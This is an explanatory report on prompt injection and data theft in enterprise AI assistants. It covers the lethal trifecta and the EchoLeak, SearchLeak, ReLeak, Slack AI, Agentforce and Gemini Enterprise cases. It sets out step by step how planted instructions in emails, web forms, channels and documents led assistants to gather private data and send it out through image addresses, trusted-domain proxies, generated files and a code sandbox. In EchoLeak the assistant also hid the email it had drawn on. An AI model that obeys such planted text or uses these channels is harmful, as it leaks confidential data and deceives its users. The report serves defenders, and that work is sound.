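# Prompt injection, data theft and outside security testing in enterprise chatbot platforms

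## What is an enterprise chatbot platform, and how can it leak data?

An enterprise chatbot platform is a chatbot or AI agent that a company runs for its staff or customers and connects to its own data and systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, uses a company's emails, documents and meetings to answer questions. Other platforms let customers track an order or let staff search old project files. Each platform is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model itself has no information about a particular company's contracts or last week's meetings, so the platform has to find that material and add it to the text the model receives. The platform's design largely determines what can leak.

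Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation. An attacker can get internal data out of a chatbot platform by manipulating the model into revealing data it is allowed to read, or by getting past a faulty login or permission check, which need not involve the model. The first route is newer and harder to understand, and following it requires knowing how the platform handles an ordinary request.

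### One request, from question to answer

Suppose Anna, an office worker, asks her company's assistant, Microsoft Copilot, when the contract with the cleaning firm ends. According to Microsoft's documentation, Anna has already signed in under the same login rules that her company sets for its other Microsoft services, and Copilot searches the company's data for relevant material before it sends anything to the model. This step is called retrieval, and Microsoft calls tying an answer to real documents in this way "grounding". The search uses Anna's permissions, so if the contract is in a folder that only the legal department can open, the search does not return it and the model never receives it.

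Next, the platform assembles the text the model will process, known as the context. It usually contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), Anna's question, the earlier conversation and the retrieved passages. The model generates an answer from this context, and the platform sends it to the app on Anna's screen.

Besides informing Anna, the output can cause software to act. If it contains an image, the app may fetch that image from whatever server holds it. The output may also be a tool call, a request in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. A system that works through many such rounds on its own is usually called an agent.

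Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, attachments and the public web as possible sources for Copilot's answers. It has also replaced the separate "Work" and "Web" tabs with a single switch for work data, so that one answer can draw on both internal files and public web pages. The switch is on by default for users with the add-on licence.

All of this respects Anna's permissions, but permissions determine only who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Anna may read a stranger's email once it reaches her inbox, so a system that is working correctly can retrieve that email and place it in the context beside the confidential contract.

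### Direct and indirect prompt injection

If the stranger's email contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a passage into French but carried out a different order contained in the passage. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw, because companies were already building products by joining customers' text onto their own instructions.

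In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads, such as an email, a file or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that everyone had until then assumed the attacker was the user. They showed on Bing's chatbot and their own test applications that an attacker could steer a model remotely by planting text where the model would retrieve it. The systems they listed as at risk included personal assistants that read emails, hold personal data and send messages.

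David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The candidate can do this without an account on the recruiter's system.

For a company, direct and indirect injection differ mainly in whose permissions the attacker can use. A user who attacks the assistant directly should obtain at most what that user could already see, and perhaps the system prompt, provided the permission checks hold. In indirect injection, the assistant acts on the attacker's text with the victim's permissions. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and David C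 describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

Many people also say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, treats the two as separate problems and thinks confusing them does harm. Developers who think injection is a way to make a chatbot say embarrassing things tend to conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and leave their own products vulnerable.

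### Why the model has no firm boundary

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites used to paste a visitor's input directly into a database command, so a visitor could type a fragment of a command and the database would run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in, and Willison named prompt injection after it. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the program sets the structure of the command first and supplies the input separately, so the database can never read the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture.

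*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no equivalent, and training teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. The model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. David C therefore warns that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

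Developers tag each stretch of text in the context as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and training is supposed to teach the model how much authority each carries. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether the model relies on these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with tags that marked the entire conversation as user messages, which shows that the model was going by how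 the text sounded.

That case study used one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also found that the confusion predicts leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation. The proof depends on that condition, which some researchers are trying to remove. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model design that rotates the numerical representation of data, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it arrives as instruction or as data. Models built this way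 separated the two better, even without special safety training, but the design does not guarantee complete separation.

Complete separation would still not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a false account number in an invoice could end up in a payment.

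Most injection attempts failed in recent tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct attacks. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and none succeeded. Willison still advised against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That advice is sound even at 99.79% resistance, because about one attack in 480 gets through and an attacker can easily send more emails.

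### The lethal trifecta

If a model cannot be made safe with certainty, it matters what the model can do when deceived. Willison gave the best-known account of this in June 2025 with the "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Any feature that allows outside communication is an exit channel. This includes loading an image or fetching a web page, since a request to an outside server can carry information to whoever runs that server.

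An invented example shows how the three depend on each other. A biscuit maker keeps the name of its next flavour in a product folder. An outsider sends the sales department a price enquiry containing an instruction that human readers will not notice, telling any assistant that processes the message to send the flavour's name to the outsider's website. The sales manager asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction, it looks in the folder, finds the name and sends it to the website.

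If the company had given the assistant only the enquiry and no private data, the model might still follow the planted line, but it would have nothing private to send. If the assistant could open the folder and the web but read only what the company's own staff had written, the enquiry would never enter the context, so there would be no planted line to follow. If the assistant read both the enquiry and the folder but the platform blocked every exit channel, the worst outcome would be a summary that mentioned Lemon Thunder for no apparent reason, shown to a manager who could have opened the folder anyway. That would be a nuisance, but the secret would stay inside the company.

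One of the three can easily remain after it seems to have been removed. An assistant that has lost access to the product folder but can still search the manager's mailbox has plenty of private data left. Documents written by staff often contain text copied from outside. Exit channels are the most numerous. Willison calls them "almost limitless", and even a link that the user has to click can carry data out.

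Vendors nevertheless tend to respond to leaks by closing the channel through which the data left. By Willison's account, they promptly fixed almost all the leaks that researchers had reported in well-known products, usually in this way. They probably prefer it because an assistant that can read neither company data nor incoming mail is of little use. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reasons similarly, distinguishing a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, from a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Closing a channel stops the leak but leaves the model as easy to deceive as before, so an attacker who finds another channel can start again.

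### The route around the model

The other way to reach internal data is through an access-control flaw, a fault that lets someone read or do things they should not be allowed to. A login establishes who a user is, and a permission check decides what that user may read or do. On a chatbot platform, both have to work in the chat page, the programming interfaces behind it, the database that stores conversations and uploaded files, and every connected tool. If any of these provides data without checking, an outsider can collect the data there, however well the model resists manipulation. The case of Lilli, the AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, is an example.

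Access-control flaws are more familiar than prompt injection and in one respect easier to fix. A missing check tends to fail the same way every time, and developers can close that particular flaw by adding the check. Prompt injection is less predictable because the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and David C advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains after every product and filter is in place. However, a missing check on a central database may expose every user's records at once, while an injection normally reaches only what its victim can access.

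Both routes pass through the tool call. Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up orders, and the order system returns any order the model requests. A customer who asks about a neighbour's delivery may then be given the details. The failure is in the order system's permission check, although it would look like the chatbot's fault. A system prompt telling the model to show customers only their own orders can't replace that check. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user may do. Permissions also affect how much damage a successful injection can do. If an employee's account can open half the company's files, an assistant acting for that employee can open them too.

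### How researchers label and report flaws

Reports on both kinds of flaw use the same terms. A zero-click attack works without the victim opening or clicking anything malicious, as with the biscuit maker's sales manager. A one-click attack requires the victim to click one link. A CVE is a public identifier for a specific vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) described as another instance of the trifecta. CVSS scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

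A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's published rules for receiving reports of security flaws. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports within a stated scope. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline.

Reports of such findings often describe data as "exposed," which can mean three different things. Data is reachable if a tester could have read it, accessed if the tester did read it, and taken if the tester copied it out.

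## How did researchers get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

The best-documented leaks in an enterprise chatbot platform are from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of flaws in Copilot, named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. An attacker could have used any of them to send a company's internal data to an outside server. Microsoft has fixed all three, and no evidence has emerged that criminals used them.

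Copilot was designed to read both private data and content from strangers, such as incoming email, which gave it two parts of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft had added several defenses to block the third part, an exit channel for the data, and the researchers spent much of their effort getting past them.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

In January 2025, Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found a zero-click attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked internally. They wanted to know whether AI assistants had an equivalent of the zero-click attacks that let criminals take over mobile phones.

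According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the Aim team's own write-up, an attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company, and Aim knew of no setting that the company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

The attack worked only if the victim used Copilot, although some news reports described an assistant that read and obeyed incoming mail in the background. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent messages. Retrieval then places the email in the context. The attack therefore depended on retrieval selecting the hostile email from everything else in the mailbox. Aim found that one email could be retrieved in response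 to questions on a variety of subjects, so the attacker did not have to guess exactly what the victim would ask.

Microsoft had several safeguards, beginning with a filter that screens incoming content for prompt injection. Aim's email got through because it read like a request to its human recipient. Office email is full of requests to find and send things, so an attack worded this way is hard for such a filter to detect.

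Aim's initial idea was for the email to instruct the model to write the private data into the address of a link to the attacker's server. If the victim clicked the link, the server would record the address, including the data. Microsoft had anticipated this and made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window converts into formatted text, and Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The software that removed links recognised the usual form but missed others.

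That attack worked, but the user had to click the link once. To remove the need for a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image. A browser fetches images automatically, and the request would carry the data in the image's address. The gap in Copilot's link removal also applied to images.

The next obstacle was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, a list of the servers from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked connections to it. Many of Microsoft's own services were on the list, however, and some of those would fetch material from any address a visitor gave them. Aim first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites and shared files, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. It then found one in Teams, the chat and meetings app, that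 required nothing from the victim. The browser requested an image from the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server. The policy did not prevent this second connection because it restricts only the browser.

Copilot also normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have led a suspicious user back to the email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and the model followed that instruction. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen nothing more unusual than a broken image.

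An attacker could reach any data in the model's context. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the conversation, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could retrieve data from the victim's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations. The attacker did not need to know what any of these contained, because the planted text could have the model pick out the most sensitive item.

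#### How new was it?

Aim called the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. On this view, Copilot's error came before any image loaded, when an email from outside the company directed the model to internal information. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either added controls or a redesign that separates instructions from data more clearly.

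Aim also presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison found it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into the address of a link or image. Both descriptions seem fair. Earlier demonstrations used the same basic method, but they had usually needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page, or could extract only very restricted data. Aim overcame both limits in a product that thousands of companies were using, despite safeguards that many developers regarded as good practice.

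Reddy and Gujral's case study calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. Aim developed the attack as a proof of concept against a real product with real defences, and nobody is known to have lost data to it.

#### The five-month repair

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss considered very long for a problem of this kind. He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a type of flaw they had not handled before. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, then found further related problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until the repair was complete to publish, and Microsoft released its advisory on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

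Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content before the model receives it. They add that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, which makes the assistant safer but leaves it with less information to use.

In a statement to Goldman, Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted." Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but he also knew of no evidence that anyone had been targeted.

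Customers could hardly have checked Microsoft's assurance themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the leak gave users and system administrators no visible sign. The assurance therefore rests mainly on Microsoft's own records, and Microsoft did not say in its statement what it had examined.

### SearchLeak: three faults and one click

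A year later another security company, Varonis, attacked a different part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise search page, where an employee types a question and Copilot looks through the company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes how one click on a link could make that page search the victim's data and send a result to the attacker.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, and most protection against malicious links checks where they go. An email filter that blocks suspicious domains would probably have let this one through, and an employee who checked the domain before clicking would have seen Microsoft's. The attacker could send the link by email or any chat app and needed no account on the victim's system.

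Suppose Anna, the office worker from the earlier example, receives such a link and clicks it while signed in to her company's account.

Anna's browser opened the search page with a query already filled in from the link, a common feature that lets people share searches. Copilot treated the query text as instructions, and the page ran them as soon as it opened. Varonis calls this fault parameter-to-prompt injection. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text arrived in an email, so software could at least identify it as someone else's writing. Here it arrived in the field meant for Anna's own request, so even a model that followed only its user's instructions would have followed the attacker's.

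Copilot now searches Anna's mailbox as instructed, finds an email and begins to write an answer. The answer contains an image whose address includes the email's title. Microsoft had also guarded against this by wrapping Copilot's output in a marker that makes the browser show formatting code as plain text, so an image command would appear on the screen as harmless characters.

However, the wrapping happened only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers piece by piece as the model generates them, so the browser briefly treated the image command as a real one and sent its request before the safeguard converted the command into text. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

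The search page also had a content security policy, so the request still could not go directly to the attacker. But the policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing has a feature that fetches a picture the user supplies and searches for similar ones. The image address in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to Bing and named a picture on the attacker's server, with the email's title in the picture's address. When Bing tried to fetch the picture, the attacker's server recorded the title. This kind of fault is called server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a company's server to send a request the outsider has chosen.

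#### Why the attack needed all three

On its own, each fault would have been much less useful to the attacker. If the search page had treated the text in the link only as search terms, Anna would have seen an odd search with poor results, and the attacker could not have put an image into Copilot's answer. Without that image, the attacker could not have exploited the slow safeguard or the Bing feature.

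If Microsoft had neutralised the output before the browser displayed any of it, Copilot would still have followed the instructions and searched the mailbox. Anna would have seen strange text containing the title of her email, but her browser would not have sent any request.

If Bing had not fetched pictures from arbitrary addresses, or if the policy had excluded Bing, the image command would still have reached the browser in time, but the browser would have refused to carry it out and the title would have stayed on Anna's screen.

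Two of the three faults are of types that web developers have known about for well over a decade. Varonis argues that the injection made them exploitable, since an ordinary search page cannot read a mailbox and build an image address from what it finds. The company therefore advises developers to clean the output at the moment of display and to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to get out.

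Fixing any one of the faults would have stopped SearchLeak. That is encouraging for defenders with several layers of protection, but it also means that a vendor can block a published attack while leaving most of the faults it used available to other attackers.

#### What was reachable, and when Microsoft fixed it

An attacker could reach anything the victim could open, including emails, calendar entries, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint or in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Varonis gives salary data and acquisition plans as examples. The demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email. But many services put login codes in the subject line, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that these codes often remain valid for several minutes. An attacker who obtained one in time might be able to get into another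 account.

Varonis does not say in its account when it reported the flaw. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the identifier, CVE-2026-42824, was reserved on 30 April 2026, so Microsoft probably knew of the problem by then. Microsoft published its official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. The advisory classes the flaw as command injection, an older category for software that fails to neutralise special characters in its input. This category fits slightly awkwardly because the instructions in the link could be ordinary English.

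Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) and other public records differ on details that affect its numerical score. The company again fixed the problem on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act. According to The Next Web, Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

#### Two related flaws in the consumer product

Varonis had tried the same approach earlier on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. That attack, Reprompt, also began with one click on a link that carried instructions. Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The researchers were surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise search page, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

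In August 2026 Varonis published another attack chain, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with Copilot's persistent memory, which keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacker could plant material in that memory to get around the guardrails. Planted material can outlast the conversation it arrived in. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its servers.

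### ReLeak: three more ways out

After Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, the researchers who had found EchoLeak worked as Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 they published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new zero-click attack chains against Copilot.

As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email that the victim left unopened. Later, the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's injection filter again failed to stop instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Copilot then gathered confidential information that the victim had permission to access. The attacks differed in how they sent that information out, as the following table shows.

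| Exit channel | Identifier | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing | 15 November |
| A file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| The code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | The code that Copilot ran | 17 September |

These identifiers and dates come from Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), which draws on an article from the security news site BleepingComputer, gives the same report and repair dates. The sandbox repair therefore took four to seven weeks, and the other two repairs took roughly three months.

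#### The image

In the image chain, Copilot placed confidential data in the address of an image, the victim's browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report based on Cato's post, notes that the chain resembled SearchLeak, with the main difference that SearchLeak needed a click.

Microsoft published its SearchLeak advisory on 4 June. By 20 August at the latest, Cato had reported that Bing could again be used to get data out of Copilot. Either Microsoft's earlier fix had dealt with another part of the SearchLeak chain, or Cato found a different way of using Bing.

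Ravia had published the full list of approved image sources, including Bing, in the EchoLeak account in 2025. Microsoft closed the route through Teams that Aim had demonstrated, but a year later Varonis found one through another service on the same list. Removing every such service would presumably break features that customers use, since Copilot needs to load legitimate pictures from somewhere. But a reviewer could have checked whether each service on the list would fetch an address supplied by a stranger.

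#### The generated file

Copilot can also create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. In the file chain, the planted email caused Copilot to put a link containing confidential data into one of these files. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they followed the link and sent the data to the attacker.

The victim did not have to open the file. In Cato's tests, the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat had ended, and closing the window after noticing something odd would not have protected the victim. The browser's content security policy could not block the requests because they came from Microsoft's own systems, not the browser.

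This chain depended on an assumption that employees write their own documents. If they do, a background service that follows links in those documents may seem to carry little risk. Once an assistant can write documents on an outsider's instructions, the same service can be used to send data out, even if its code has not changed.

#### The sandbox

The last chain needed no intermediary. Copilot has a code interpreter, a tool that lets it write and run small Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Running programs written by a model is risky, so Microsoft runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox.

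Cato's researchers got code in the sandbox to send confidential data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had promised that the code interpreter could not communicate with anything. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and repaired it first. It is also the most serious of the three failures for anyone assessing the product from its documentation, because a customer worried about prompt injection might reasonably have accepted the code interpreter based on that promise.

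#### What Microsoft and Cato said about customers

Cato said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, though Microsoft is far better placed to know. According to Faisal, Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they did not need to act because it had again fixed the flaws on its own servers. Two of the three identifiers were still marked as reserved when Cato published, so their full public records had not yet appeared.

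### The same weakness with new abilities

All these attacks began with prompt injection. Microsoft's fixes blocked particular routes, and the researchers then found others. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. Cato sells security for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Varonis does in similar ones, but the sequence of Microsoft's fixes supports it.

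EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over about a year, and Reprompt concerned the consumer product. The Next Web therefore overstated the case in June 2026 when it described them as three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. Cato later provided better evidence when it found a way to send data out through Bing so soon after the SearchLeak repair.

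Microsoft's own services recur in these attacks because a large company's products are built to fetch things for each other, and each counts as a safe destination on a list of trusted domains. Teams, Bing and the file-processing system all then contacted addresses that an attacker had chosen. The request from the victim's browser looked like normal traffic to Microsoft, except in the case of the generated file, which did not involve the browser. A company that monitors its employees' connections for unfamiliar destinations would have had little to notice.

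In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot only had to write an answer, and the data leaked when the browser displayed it. By the time of ReLeak, Copilot could also save files and run programs, and each of these abilities gave attackers another way to get data out. The attacks also depended less on what the victim's screen displayed. Perfect filtering of Copilot's answers would have stopped the EchoLeak image, but not a link inside a saved spreadsheet or a request sent from the sandbox.

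Attackers may also be gaining more control. The sender of an EchoLeak email had to anticipate what the model would find, because they could not add instructions later. In August 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described work at the security company Rubrik in which a malicious document opened a continuing, two-way channel into a victim's Copilot session. The attacker could read each response before deciding what to ask next, and so had less need to guess correctly the first time.

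Researchers also have better tools, such as the AI agents that Cato's team directed to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust their next attempts. Pixel Magazine describes this as a systematic exploration of the product's weaknesses. If this kind of search becomes easy, closing data leaks one at a time will be a less attractive strategy, because attackers can use similar agents to look for the next leak.

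A company that uses Copilot can do little about faults on Microsoft's servers, but it decides what the assistant can read. The Next Web suggests tightening access to data so that Copilot indexes less of it, which would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Companies that build their own agents have more to check. Antipov notes that the code interpreter is also available to agents made with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, although nobody has confirmed that the sandbox flaw extended to those agents.

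## Do other companies' assistants have the same weaknesses?

Researchers have extracted private data from assistants made by Slack, Salesforce and Google. As with Copilot, they began each attack by planting instructions that the model followed. PromptArmor, which monitors AI features in business software, published the Slack case in August 2024. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published the Salesforce case in September 2025 and the Google case that December. All three vendors have since fixed the reported flaws.

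However, an attacker needed an account inside the company to plant the text in one case and only a public web form in another. The vendors also repaired different parts of their products.

### Slack AI: a message in an empty channel

Slack is Salesforce's workplace messaging service, where users talk in channels. Any member of a company's workspace can find and read its public channels, but private channels are open only to their members. Slack AI uses the company's messages to answer questions that employees ask in ordinary language. For each question, it searches the employee's private channels and all public channels, including those the employee has never joined.

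PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how someone with an ordinary workspace account could steal an API key, a secret code that one program uses to log in to another, from another user's private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user who had saved the key later asked Slack AI for it, Slack AI retrieved both the private message and the attacker's, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. It displayed what looked like an error message with a link. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server.

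The attacker could not read the private channel, but Slack AI searched it with the victim's permissions. PromptArmor says the attacker could steal anything a user puts in a private channel. That fairly describes what was reachable, but the attacker still had to wait for someone to ask a suitable question and then click the link. In the demonstration, the model leaked only material that the victim's question had brought into the context.

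A victim would have had trouble working out what had happened. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the victim's private message, and the attacker's post was not on the first page of search results. In another demonstration, PromptArmor used the same method to add a phishing link to a summary of a colleague's messages. Slack AI cited the attacker's channel that time, so its citations were apparently unreliable.

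On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought a malicious document would probably work as well as a malicious message. If so, the attacker would no longer need an account, since an employee might download the document and upload it to Slack without noticing the instruction in it.

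On 19 August, after several exchanges, Slack told PromptArmor that its evidence was insufficient. Slack wrote that the information in PromptArmor's first video had come from a public channel, and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". Slack was right about the permissions, but the harm came from what Slack AI did with another person's private message after reading the attacker's public one. PromptArmor, which praised Slack's security team for its prompt replies, published its findings the next day so that customers could turn off the riskier settings.

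Slack released a patch on the day of publication. The next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account could "phish users for certain data" in "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not say what the patch changed. Slack may have made the model harder to deceive, or it may only have stopped the model from writing that kind of link.

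### Agentforce: a web form and a five-dollar domain

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's customers and its dealings with them. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with this database. Many companies that use Salesforce put a form on their website for people interested in their products. The answers go directly into the CRM as a "lead", a possible customer for the sales staff to follow up.

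Noma found that an attacker could add instructions for the agent to this form. In Noma's account, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, an employee later asked Agentforce to look at the lead and draft a reply. The agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. It looked up other leads' email addresses and sent them out in an image URL, as in EchoLeak.

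The attacker needed no account and could be fairly sure that the agent would read the planted text, because sales staff deal with new leads as part of their job. The sender of an EchoLeak email can only hope that a later question will retrieve it. The planted text also stays in the database until somebody asks about that lead, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions as well as applying Salesforce's fix.

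Noma does not say whether the agent used the employee's permissions or its own account. Either would have given the attacker far more access than a website visitor should have, since a visitor can add a record to the CRM but cannot read any.

Like Copilot, Agentforce had a content security policy. One domain on its approved list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then treated Noma's server as trusted. Noma considers this step essential to the attack.

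Noma also considers it a weakness that Agentforce answered general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce. This probably mattered less than the other faults, because an agent limited to sales topics could still have obeyed an instruction to list the email addresses of sales leads.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, and Noma published its findings on 25 September, when patches were available. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the flaw's CVSS score as 9.1, later updated to 9.4, both in the critical range. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce re-secured the expired domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved addresses. A Salesforce spokesperson said in a statement published by Salesforce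 Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

*ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025), a short comment on the case, called it a "classic lethal trifecta" bug. The CRM held the private data, the form brought in untrusted text, and the image carried the data out. Salesforce's published changes affect only the last of these. The form still puts text from strangers into the database, because that is its purpose.

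Trusted URLs also depend on a list of approved domains, the same kind of list that had failed. Such a list protects customers only while the vendor controls every domain on it, or at least knows who does. Noma reports that Salesforce added controls to keep its trusted domains properly maintained, which should make another such lapse less likely.

### Gemini Enterprise: a shared document

Gemini Enterprise is Google's platform for company AI assistants. It can search an organisation's Gmail, Calendar, Google Docs and other connected sources. Noma called its attack on the platform GeminiJack.

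The attacker could send an employee an email or a calendar invitation, or share a document with them. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* explains that the employee did not have to open any of these. For instance, a planted document about budgets could sit unread until an employee asked Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets. Retrieval would then find the document, and the model would follow the instruction inside it.

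That instruction could start a new search on a different subject, such as salaries or legal matters. The employee would receive the budget information as usual, but the answer would also contain an image whose address carried the results of the new search to the attacker's server.

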